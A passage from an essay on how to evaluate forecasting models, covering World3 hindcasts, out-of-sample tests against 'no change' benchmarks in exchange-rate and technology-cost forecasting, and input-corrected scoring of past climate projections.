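| Industrial output per head | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per head | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
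| Pollution (carbon dioxide) | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run fits best overall, but its perfect score on population is partly luck. It overestimated both births and deaths, and the errors cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues had warned of this kind of false success. The standard run also did worse on rates of change than on levels. By 2000, for instance, pollution in the model was rising 80% too fast.

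The other two scenarios assumed policies and technologies that the world did not adopt in the 1970s, so their poor fit mainly reflects those assumptions rather than a flaw in the model. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model.

He nevertheless saw some validation in the result. Because the subsystems are so closely linked, he argued, a serious flaw in one would spread to the others and cause several mismatches with the data. This is plausible for a flaw in a mechanism that was active between 1970 and 2000, but a missing mechanism that only becomes important later causes no mismatch during those years.

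Turner extended the data to 2010 in his second study and again found that the standard run fitted best. He compared the data with the model runs by eye and did not recalculate the error statistics. His series for industrial output ended in 2007, before the financial crisis, so it could not be used to test his suggestion that the crisis might be an early stage of the collapse.

Turner also answered the complaint that World3 is too sensitive to its parameters. Earlier critics had changed three industrial parameters by 10% from 1970 onwards and obtained very different curves. Turner repeated the experiment and found that the change only delayed the collapse. He added that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. But those forty years covered only growth, and small parameter changes may have little effect on the model's output during growth while greatly changing when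 and how growth ends.

### Four endings that fit the same past

Branderhorst's thesis, which Turner supervised and which became a 2021 journal article under the name Gaya Herrington, shows the problem most clearly. Branderhorst used the 2004 version of World3, which the MIT team had last recalibrated to data for 1990, and compared four scenarios with data on ten variables that mostly ended between 2016 and 2018. Branderhorst measured the difference in level (with a tolerance of 20%), the difference in the rate of change over the last five years (50%) and the normalised root mean square deviation (20%).

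A scenario scored a point on a variable if it was the closest and at least one data series was within all the tolerances. Tied scenarios each got a point. The table also shows three of the differences in level.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Ending | Population | Food per head | Welfare | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Historical averages | Collapse from resource depletion | −6% | −13% | −3% | 4 |
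| BAU2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | −5% | −12% | −1% | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | BAU2 plus very rapid technical progress | Moderate decline, no collapse | −5% | −11% | 0% | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology plus new social priorities from 2002 | Stable population and high welfare | −11% | −8% | 0% | 3 |

On these three variables, all four scenarios were within 13% of the data, although two end in collapse and one in lasting prosperity. Branderhorst had expected BAU to fit best, but found that BAU2 and comprehensive technology did, almost equally well. The scenarios fit similarly because they are runs of the same model and diverge mainly after 2020, once their different assumptions have had time to take effect. For resources and pollution, which cause the two collapses, the differences from the data were practically identical in all four scenarios, so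 neither variable could help to choose between the endings.

A simple growth curve shows why this happens. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially at first, then levels off below a ceiling K. If it would have reached E without the ceiling, its actual level is roughly E/(1 + E/K). When E is 10, a ceiling of 100 gives a level of 9.1 and a ceiling of 200 gives 9.5. That 5% difference is too small to detect in data that may be off by 10%. When E is 1,000, the levels are 91 and 167. Even a long record fits both ceilings equally well if the quantity stays far below them.

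The points depended on small details. On welfare, comprehensive technology won because its rate of change was 42% off, compared with 66% for BAU2 and 70% for stabilised world. All three were within 1% of the observed level. Branderhorst noted that one more year of data could change the result. The close match in level is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Branderhorst had rescaled the welfare data to agree with the model in 2000. For industrial output, Branderhorst relaxed the 50% limit to include two scenarios that missed it by 12 and 14 percentage points.

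The rates of change are some evidence against the model. By the end of the comparison, food per head was falling in all four scenarios and the death rate had begun to rise. In the data, food per head was still increasing, at least until the series ended in 2013, and the death rate was not rising. Industrial output per head had stalled in BAU but kept growing in reality. A downturn should appear first in these variables, so these mismatches deserve more weight than a good match during the years of growth. But a delay of a few years would explain the mismatches equally well, and the MIT team never claimed to predict exact dates.

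Branderhorst also repeated the comparison with the 1972 version of World3. Turner's second study had given that version's standard run six points and comprehensive technology three. With the newer data, the standard run scored three and comprehensive technology four, so the apparent winner had changed in about five years.

BAU2 and comprehensive technology both show growth halting within about three decades, and Branderhorst concluded that society can expect this. But the two scenarios' agreement is not independent evidence, because they come from the same equations and may share a mistake.

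### Refitting the model to newer data

In 2023, Nebel, Kling and colleagues tried to improve the fit in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. They used a computer program to vary 35 selected parameters one at a time, keeping each change that reduced the total error, rather than fitting each parameter to its own data. The total error combined eight series, with weights of 1 for population, 0.7 each for food, welfare and the ecological footprint, and 0.5 each for industrial output, pollution, resources and services. Most of the data covered the last fifty years.

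The total error fell by 18% compared with BAU. Industrial output, pollution and services fitted much better, while food and resources fitted slightly worse and the error for welfare doubled. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse caused by resource depletion, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later. The peak in pollution moves back by about 50 years.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible. Such values may be compensating for faults elsewhere in the model, so the better fit doesn't show that the new parameters are closer to the true values.

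The recalibration also did not settle the size of the original resource stock, which largely determines how growth ends in the model. A search that started from BAU's stock ended slightly below it, while one that started from twice that stock ended between the two starting values, with a slightly lower total error. Nebel and colleagues also found that BAU fitted a little better than BAU2, the reverse of Branderhorst's ranking, though both studies used the 2004 version of World3 and similar data. The ranking of the scenarios depends on how the analyst measures and weights the errors.

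Nebel and colleagues held back no data for testing, so their improved fit is a result of calibration. They point to a few signs of an actual turn, including a fall in the welfare index after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020. Both coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers accept that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events. They also warn that the calibrated relations apply only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse.

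### What the fit implies about prices

Turner defends the absence of prices by arguing that the calibrated relations already reflect how the economy responded to scarcity and abundance. This works only while the usual relations hold, as with a fitted regression weight. By Turner's estimates, between 87% and 96% of the world's original energy resources remained in 1970, and between 76% and 91% in 2000. In World3, extraction costs rise steeply only after half of the original resources are gone. So by 2000 the world had not reached the conditions in which the critics expect prices to prevent a collapse.

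The good fit supports only the claim that leaving out prices did little to reduce World3's accuracy about growth while resources were plentiful. It provides almost no evidence about what prices would do once resources became scarce, so neither the critics nor the modellers can use it to show whether prices would prevent a collapse.

Resources turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed, as Jørgen Randers, one of its creators, acknowledged in 2000. Economists can attribute this to prices and technology, which made poorer and deeper deposits worth exploiting. The modellers can instead double the model's initial stock, as they do in BAU2. Either change postpones the shortage, so the total supply is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

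More direct evidence has to come from testing the mechanism itself. Turner looked at how much energy oil producers obtain per unit of energy they use. Estimates of 10 to 20 units imply that extraction takes 5% to 10% of the energy produced, which agrees with World3's figure for when half the resource is left. This supports the flat part of the cost curve for one resource, but not the steep part that causes the collapse.

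Turner also ran World3 with better extraction technology, which kept extraction costs low until only about a tenth of the resource remained. The collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. Demand in this run still depended on population and industrial output, with no switch to substitutes as the resource ran down, so the run tests cheaper extraction but leaves out much of what economists mean by a price mechanism.

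Resource prices would also do less to prevent a collapse from pollution, because polluters seldom pay the full cost of the damage. The important part of the model is again untested. In World3, life expectancy falls by 10% when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level, but by 2000, Turner's measure of pollution, the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900, was less than three times its 1970 level.

These studies ranked World3's scenarios against one another but did not compare World3 with a rival model. All the scenarios showed growth until 2000, and so would a forecast that simply continued the trends of 1970. Without a score for that forecast, nobody can tell how much World3's feedbacks contributed to the fit.

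## Out-of-sample tests against simple benchmarks

Out-of-sample tests usually include the simple benchmark that the World3 studies lacked.

### Forecasting from past dates

The evaluator chooses a past date, such as the end of 1990, fits the model only to data available then, and compares its forecast for 1991 with what happened. The evaluator then moves the date forward a year, refits the model and forecasts 1992. Repeating this to the end of the record produces a series of forecast errors.

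Each refit can use all earlier data (a recursive scheme) or only a recent stretch (a rolling scheme). A short window adapts faster after a structural break but leaves less data for estimating the parameters. *Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013), a survey of currency forecasting, lists studies with windows from 42 to 216 observations, and the choice of window sometimes changed the conclusion about a model.

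The usual skill score compares average squared errors:

skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error)/(benchmark's mean squared error)

A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table shows four forecasts of a change. The rival is the original model with a disputed driver added.

| | Actual change | "No change" | Original model | Rival model |
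|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +3 | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Round 2 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Round 3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Round 4 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Mean squared error | | 4.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Skill | | 0 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

### Equal accuracy and encompassing

The original model's score of 0.61 could be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks this using the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors in each round. For "no change" and the original model, the differences are 8, 0, 3 and 0, which average 2.75. Dividing this average by its standard error of 1.9 gives about 1.5. That is below the conventional threshold of about 2, so we cannot rule out equal accuracy from these four rounds. Forty rounds with the same average and spread would give 4.6.

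The critic claims that the original model lacks information that the omitted driver would supply. A forecast encompassing test examines this claim more directly than a comparison of accuracy does. The evaluator combines the two forecasts, with weight w on the rival and 1 − w on the original, and finds the w that would have minimized the errors. If w is indistinguishable from zero, the original forecast "encompasses" the rival, meaning that the rival adds nothing to it. If w is clearly positive, the rival contains useful information that the original lacks.

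In the table, the rival is less accurate than the original, so the critic would lose a comparison based on accuracy alone. But the best w is 0.45, and the mixture has a mean squared error of only 0.17, because the rival usually corrects the original in the right direction but goes too far. The driver therefore belongs in the model, with a smaller weight than the rival gives it. This example has only four rounds, so it only illustrates the arithmetic. In a real test, the evaluator should also check the mixture on later data.

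The rival should differ from the original only in the disputed driver, since otherwise its success may come from something else. As in a hindcast, the driver must also have departed from its usual course during the test years. Otherwise, w will be close to zero even if the driver has a strong effect.

Many exchange-rate studies use a related test, devised by Todd Clark and Kenneth West, for cases where the benchmark is a special case of the larger model. Because the larger model has to estimate extra weights, it will tend to do worse than the benchmark if the extra drivers have no effect. Clark and West add back an allowance for this estimation error. If e is the benchmark's error and δ is the gap between the two forecasts, the larger model's error is e − δ, and the adjusted difference in squared errors is

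e² − (e − δ)² + δ² = 2eδ

This is positive on average when the larger model tends to move the forecast towards the outcome, which also makes w positive. As Rossi explains, the Diebold–Mariano test compares forecasts as the forecaster would have made them, while Clark and West's test checks whether the drivers have any predictive content after adjusting for estimation error. A set of drivers can therefore pass the Clark–West test in a model whose forecasts are less accurate than "no change".

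### Knowledge from after the forecast date

These scores are valid only if no information from after the forecast date influenced the forecast. Statistical agencies keep revising output, money and inflation figures for years, so a test that uses today's figures for 1998 may give the model information that nobody had in 1998. Evaluators can avoid this by using a real-time data set, which preserves the figures as agencies first published them.

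Routine data preparation can cause the same problem. If an economist fits a trend to the whole record and measures how far output is above it, every value depends partly on later years. Seasonal adjustment often has the same defect.

Hindsight in the choice of model is harder to remove than hindsight in its parameters. A researcher who designs a model in 2010 knows roughly what happened in the 1990s and has read about the models that failed, and refitting the parameters at each past date does not undo that knowledge.

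In 1995 the economist Nelson Mark reported that a model based on money and output could predict exchange rates three to four years ahead. According to Rossi, other researchers found that most of this success depended on using data published within about two years of Mark's own, and that it disappeared when they extended the sample. In related studies, the evidence weakened or vanished once researchers estimated a long-run parameter that earlier work had fixed in advance. The most reliable protection against such fragile results is to freeze a model and score it on data from after its publication.

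### How few independent trials there are

Overlapping long-run forecasts also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. With 30 years of annual data after the first forecast date, an evaluator can score 21 ten-year forecasts, but only three ten-year periods fit in the data without overlapping. Forecasts made in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so a surprise in any of those nine years affects both. If annual shocks are independent and equally large, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9. An evaluator who treats the 21 errors as independent will be far too confident in the results.

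The Diebold–Mariano test can allow for overlap by using a larger standard error, but it estimates the correction from the same few periods. Slow-moving series can also appear to predict each other well at long horizons even when they are unrelated, as in simulations Rossi cites. Testing more countries helps less than expected, because a large move in the dollar affects every exchange rate against it.

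### Exchange-rate models against "no change"

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), which tested three leading models that fitted past data reasonably well. All three related the exchange rate to the two countries' money supplies, incomes and short-term interest rates. One also included expected inflation, and another included both expected inflation and trade balances. The benchmark was a random walk, which forecasts that the rate will stay at today's value.

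The monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies started to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff used data up to November 1976 to make their first forecasts, for 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, then added a month of data, re-estimated every model and forecast again. They did this for the dollar against the German mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies.

Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual values of every driver, including future interest rates. This was a deliberate advantage, since a forecaster would not have had those values, and it meant that the models' errors could not be blamed on poor predictions of the drivers. In the main comparison, none of the three models had a smaller typical error than a forecast of "no change" for any currency at any horizon.

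They also tried versions with price levels in place of money supplies and incomes. These make it easy to see how forecast errors changed as the number of drivers grew. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of the 12-month forecasts, roughly in per cent.

| Exchange rate | No change | Prices only | Prices, interest rates, expected inflation | The same plus trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
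| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Adding drivers made the forecasts for the mark steadily worse, and the fullest model had a skill score of −0.82. For the trade-weighted dollar, each addition reduced the error, but never enough to match "no change". The benchmark did better but was still inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year. Some of the many variants that Meese and Rogoff tried did beat the benchmark. With a different measure of expected inflation, for instance, the model with trade balances beat "no change" by 2% for the trade-weighted dollar at 12 months.

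They also combined forecasts at the one-month horizon, which is close to an encompassing test. A combination of all seven estimated methods never beat the "no change" forecast. Some pairs beat it, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate, which suggests that they succeeded by chance.

The models may have failed because they had too few data to estimate the drivers' weights, even if they included the right drivers. Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested this explanation in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* by taking the weights from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. They tried 150 combinations of weights for the simplest model, 330 for the next and 660 for the largest. None beat a "no change" forecast at horizons under 12 months. The usual argument for leaving out weak drivers, that estimating their weights loses more accuracy than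 it gains, therefore cannot be the main reason the models failed.

The results changed at horizons beyond a year. At 36 months, the best combinations for the two larger models had errors about 50% smaller than those of "no change". But Meese and Rogoff had picked these combinations after seeing the results, and the best weights differed from one horizon to the next. They described this evidence as essentially in-sample. The data also covered just over eight years, too short for three separate 36-month periods.

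Among the remaining explanations, they gave most attention to an unstable demand for money, the kind of relation that later broke down in the British M1 model. They also observed that shifting parameters are in a sense equivalent to omitted variables, because some unnamed cause must be shifting them. The result therefore shows that the drivers economists had chosen, with the weights they could give them, did not supply what was missing. Exchange-rate models could still omit something important.

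### What later studies found

In their 1985 sequel, *Was It Real?*, Meese and Rogoff introduced a test that they described as valid even for overlapping long-run forecasts. The models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s than in the 1970s.

Engel, Mark and West argued in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* that beating a random walk is too strong a criterion, because the models themselves typically imply that exchange rates are hard to forecast. A currency's price, like a share price, reflects what traders expect of the future. When they learn something about next year's interest rates, the price moves at once, so little of its later movement is predictable and even a correct model can have almost no forecasting skill.

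This is a good defence of a model that has to forecast its drivers, but a weaker one against the 1983 test, which supplied the models with the drivers' later values. Even those values, though, do not show what traders had come to expect for the years beyond. Engel and colleagues also found that forecasts improved when they estimated the relation for many countries together and looked further ahead.

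Thirty years after the original result, Rossi's answer to whether exchange rates are predictable was "it depends". The traditional drivers, such as money, output and prices, did not help predict exchange rates at horizons shorter than two or three years. Two newer sets of drivers did better over short horizons: the quantities central banks respond to when they set interest rates, mainly inflation and the state of the economy, and a country's net foreign assets. Linear models with few parameters did best. But no driver worked across all countries and periods, and those that worked in one decade often failed in the next.

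*Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) challenges the pessimistic view. Its model explains monthly changes in the dollar with interest rates and inflation at home and abroad, the US trade balance, a measure of global financial risk, demand for safe and liquid assets, and the previous price-adjusted exchange rate. Between 1999 and 2023, the model accounted for 24% to 38% of the variance in monthly changes against seven currencies. Between 1973 and 1998, it accounted for only 5% to 14% without the liquidity measure, which was not available for those years.

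Engel and Wu also repeated the out-of-sample test. They estimated the model on 20 years of data, predicted the next month, then moved forward a month and did the same again, with the first prediction in March 1993. When they first calculated the Clark–West statistic, in September 1995, only the Canadian dollar was above the 5% threshold of 1.65, and the statistic was negative for three other currencies. By August 2023, all seven currencies were above the threshold. The improvement mostly remained when they left out the financial crisis of 2008–2009, though the evidence for the pound became less stable.

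Engel and Wu attribute the change to monetary policy. Once central banks credibly aimed at low inflation, a rise in inflation led traders to expect higher interest rates, which strengthened the currency. Under the looser policies of the 1970s, self-fulfilling expectations could move exchange rates independently of the usual drivers. Their estimates of when policy changed fit this account. If they are right, the 1983 models failed partly because they omitted an important driver, expectations, which a change in policy later tied to drivers that the models include.

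The test is limited evidence about forecasting, though. Like Meese and Rogoff, Engel and Wu used the drivers' actual values, in their case from the month they were predicting. Their result relies on the Clark–West statistic, so it shows that the drivers contain information but not necessarily that the model's errors were smaller. Hindsight may also have helped, because the measure of global risk draws on research published since 2000 about what had been moving the dollar.

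The seven currencies also exclude the yen and the Swiss franc, for which the model explained only about a tenth of the monthly variance and some drivers had the wrong sign. Engel and Wu point to long deflations, heavy intervention in currency markets and both currencies' appeal as safe havens. The model omits or poorly measures all of these influences, which clearly harms its results for the two currencies.

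### Technology costs

Exchange-rate models forecast badly even though they include plausible causes, while models of technology costs have forecast fairly well with almost none. The simplest cost model is a generalised form of Moore's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

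In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Some of the other formulas used more than one driver, such as cumulative production and the date, but none forecast better than Wright's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially. Suppose that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and costs fall by about 8% a year. The date then predicts costs as well as production does. If growth slows to 10% a year, Wright's law implies that costs will fall by only 3% a year, while Moore's law still implies 8%, and a test on data from the years of steady growth cannot determine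 which forecast to believe.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the constant from the last m annual changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is

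K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With K = 0.1 and 20 years of past data, the typical error in log cost is 0.10 after one year and 0.63 after 20 years. After 20 years, a cost one typical error above the forecast is therefore nearly twice the forecast.

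Farmer and Lafond tested this theory against forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies. The errors were larger than independent shocks would produce, so they allowed each year's shock to be correlated with the previous year's. Errors for very different technologies then followed roughly the same distribution once scaled by each technology's volatility. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested margin of error to a model with no causes in it. However, Farmer and Lafond selected technologies whose costs had shown a statistically significant improvement, and someone forecasting the cost of a new technology does not know whether it will belong to that group.

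More detailed models greatly underestimated how fast solar power would become cheaper. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection. The International Energy Agency's published projections also repeatedly overestimated the cost of solar electricity.

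The detailed models could include many drivers, but their builders often limited how fast solar power could grow or how cheap it could become. Those limits harmed the forecasts more than leaving out a driver would have. The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because many projections assumed a particular climate policy, and slow deployment would slow the fall in costs. Solar power is also a favourable example for trend forecasting because it was chosen after its costs had collapsed, so the tests on more than 50 technologies are better evidence for the method.

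*Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against their costs in 2019. The ranges from trend models based on Wright's and Moore's laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

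The causes still matter for policy. Moore's law implies that solar power will get cheaper even if nobody installs any more of it. Way and colleagues wanted to know what a faster energy transition would cost, so they used forecasts that depend on deployment. Their answer relies on deployment causing costs to fall. A good forecasting score cannot establish this, because people also buy more of a technology when it gets cheaper, which would produce the same correlation.

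### Why a short-run record may not carry over

A driver that departs slowly from its usual path can go unnoticed in one-year forecasts but cause large errors in long ones. Suppose annual shocks to a technology's cost are about 10%, and a materials shortage slows the yearly decline by one percentage point. After one year, omitting the shortage adds an error of about 1%, a tenth the size of the noise. After 25 years, it adds about 25%, half the size of the noise, because independent shocks partly cancel and accumulate to only about 50%.

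A model can also forecast worse at short horizons than at long ones. Exchange rates, for example, may depend on prices and money over several years even though news and changes in expectations dominate from month to month. A model built on prices and money would then lose to a "no change" forecast at short horizons but might beat it at long ones, as some studies have reported. Losing a one-month test therefore doesn't show that the model would lose over five years.

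Evaluators need to score forecasts at the horizon at which people intend to use them. For technology costs, they can check forecasts 10 or even 20 years ahead by pooling many technologies, although recessions and energy prices affect many of them at once. Evaluators of a single slow system can't pool data this way, and 50 years of data contain only two separate 25-year periods.

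## Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model

Meese and Rogoff gave exchange-rate models the actual values of their drivers to rule out wrong inputs as the cause of failure. Input correction applies the same reasoning to projections that modellers published long ago. It suits climate projections well, because projected warming is roughly the product of two numbers:

warming = (response to each unit of forcing) × (change in forcing)

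Forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside the climate system, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases increase it, while volcanoes and industry reduce it by adding aerosols, fine particles that mostly reflect sunlight. A model's physics determines how its simulated climate responds to forcing, but the change in forcing depends mainly on future emissions, which climate modellers get from other sources. A projection can miss because the forcing or the response is wrong, and it can be accurate with both wrong if the errors cancel.

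### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues made this separation for five decades of climate modelling in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both projected global temperatures and the carbon dioxide (CO2) concentrations behind them, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for a total of 17. They left the 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few. Each comparison started in the year of publication, so tuning to past data could not improve the results, and ran to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first.

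They compared the projections with observations in two ways. One was the ordinary comparison of temperature over time. The other used the implied transient climate response (TCR):

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing)

The TCR is the warming reached when CO2 has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. Doubling CO2 adds 3.7 W/m² of forcing, so a model that warms by 0.5°C while its forcing rises by 1 W/m² has an implied TCR of 0.5 × 3.7 = 1.85°C. To estimate the real world's implied TCR, Hausfather and colleagues combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of how human-caused forcing had changed. They excluded volcanic and solar forcing because temperature changes more slowly than forcing after an eruption.

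This shortcut is valid only if temperature rises in proportion to forcing. A full input correction would require rerunning each model with the forcings that occurred, but Hausfather and colleagues worked from published formulas, tables and graphs.

A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. On temperature over time, 10 of the 17 projections passed, four were too warm and three were too cool. On implied TCR, 14 passed, including five that had failed on temperature, while one that had passed on temperature failed. The table gives skill scores for some of the projections, with "no change" as the benchmark.

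| Projection | Skill on temperature over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
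| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The economist Matthew Lilley, quoted in Bet On It's *Epstein Audit I*, interprets the score as one minus the proportional error in the trend, so a score of 0.79 would mean the model was about 21% off.

The correction did not raise the average score. It raised some projections' scores and lowered others, which suggests that it does not simply hide model errors, since that would have raised nearly every score. But the consistency test is lenient because estimates of actual forcing are so uncertain. Manabe's projection passed even though its response was about 49% too strong. The 17 projections also provide far fewer than 17 independent trials, since three came from one model and all were scored against the same few decades of Earth's climate. A forecast of "no change" was a reasonable benchmark in 1970, when many scientists thought the world had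 been cooling, but by 2001 a continuation of the existing trend would have been harder to beat.

### Hansen's three scenarios

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen presented the best-known of these projections to the US Congress in 1988. His team ran one model with three scenarios. Emissions grew fastest in Scenario A, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. The team described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

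Scenario B overestimated the warming after 1988 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the average estimate of actual forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes refrigerants. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. Wrong inputs therefore account for a little over half of the error.

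Some of the remaining 21% excess arises because the model results are air temperatures everywhere, while the observed record uses water temperature over the oceans, which has risen more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate this effect at about 7% of the trend. Correcting for it would reduce the excess to about 13%, well within the uncertainty. The data therefore give no good reason to reject the model's physics, though they can't confirm that its response was exactly right.

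Scenario C did fairly well on temperature but failed the test on implied TCR, with a response that looked about 72% too strong, even though it came from the same model as Scenario B. It failed because its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000 while the oceans were still warming in response to earlier increases. If forcing rises by 0.5 W/m² in one decade and then stays constant, temperature might rise by 0.2°C in that decade and by another 0.1°C in the next. The implied TCR would then be 1.5°C after ten years and 2.2°C after twenty, although the climate's sensitivity had not changed.

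The opposite happened in Scenario A, where forcing grew almost twice as fast as in reality and temperature lagged behind, so the model's response looks nearly 20% too weak. Dividing by forcing works for Scenario B, whose assumed path was fairly close to the real one, but becomes unreliable as the two diverge. Only a rerun with the actual forcings would avoid the problem. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction does not work well for Scenario C.

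### Two omissions that cancelled out

Mitchell's 1970 projection has one of the highest scores on temperature and one of the lowest on response. Like several others from the 1970s, it omitted two important drivers with opposite effects.

One omission was the heat that the oceans absorb. The climate scientists Jochem Marotzke and Piers Forster, in an explanation reproduced by the website Skeptical Science, write the energy balance over a period of steady warming as

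ΔT = ΔF/(α + κ)

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔF is the change in forcing. The parameter α is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the extra heat the oceans take up. With α = 1.3 and κ = 0.7, each unit of forcing produces 0.50°C of warming. In the early models, the atmosphere adjusted to new forcing at once, which is equivalent to setting κ to zero. Each unit of forcing then produces 0.77°C of warming, 54% too much.

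The other omission was every forcing except CO2. Nic Lewis, an independent climate researcher, estimates that total forcing since 1970 has grown more than 50% faster than the forcing from CO2 alone. A model that includes only CO2 and gets its concentration right would therefore include about two-thirds of the actual increase in forcing. Multiplying 0.67 by 1.54 gives 1.03, so a model with both omissions projects almost exactly the right warming.

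Mitchell's case is close to this calculation. His was the only 1970s projection in the study whose CO2 growth matched reality, and its response was about 59% too strong. Most of the others assumed that CO2 would rise faster than it did, a third error that partly offset the omission of methane and other gases.

A score on temperature alone cannot reveal any of this, because it tests only the product of response and forcing. A response of 0.50 with a forcing of 1.2 gives the same warming as a response of 0.75 with a forcing of 0.8. The difference matters when the model is used for a different scenario. If the other forcings stopped growing while CO2 forcing kept growing, the actual increase in forcing would match the CO2-only figure, and the model would overestimate the warming by about half. If all forcing stopped growing, the model would show warming stopping immediately, but the real oceans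 would keep warming for decades.

Scoring the response separately shows when errors in the response and the forcing cancel, but errors within the response can still cancel each other. With α = 1.0 and κ = 1.0, each unit of forcing produces 0.50°C of warming, as in the earlier example. Once the oceans have finished warming, however, doubled CO2 produces 3.7°C of warming instead of 2.8°C. To tell the two cases apart, scientists need measurements of ocean heat as well as surface temperature.

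A forecast can also succeed despite a mistaken explanation. Wallace Broecker's 1975 paper predicted that natural cooling would soon give way to warming, which CO2 would amplify. Warming began within two years, and the projection scores well on both measures. Yet Broecker (2017), in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, called the original analysis flawed.

Correcting the inputs also showed that one model was itself wrong. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 model projected far too little warming, and it still failed after allowing for forcing. According to Schmidt, this was mainly because it left out the adjustment of the stratosphere and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his new calculation with Starley Thompson in 1981 scored 0.76 on temperature and 0.82 on response. Critics of the 1971 model would have been right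 to demand better physics, because new emissions figures would not have fixed it.

### Are the models still too sensitive?

The economist Ross McKitrick disputes the conclusions Hausfather and colleagues drew from their tests. He argues that natural fluctuations made the models look more accurate than they were. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the early part of the period after 1988, which steepened the later rise. El Niño events, recurring warmings of the tropical Pacific that raise global temperature for a year or so, also affected the trend. When McKitrick removed both influences from one temperature record, the observed trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C a decade, compared with 0.28°C in Scenario B.

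After allowing for Scenario B's excess forcing, the model's response would be about 10% too strong on the original version of that record and 47% too strong on the adjusted one. But Scenarios B and C also included a volcanic eruption, so removing Pinatubo's effect only from the observations makes the comparison uneven. McKitrick also found no significant difference between the original and adjusted trends.

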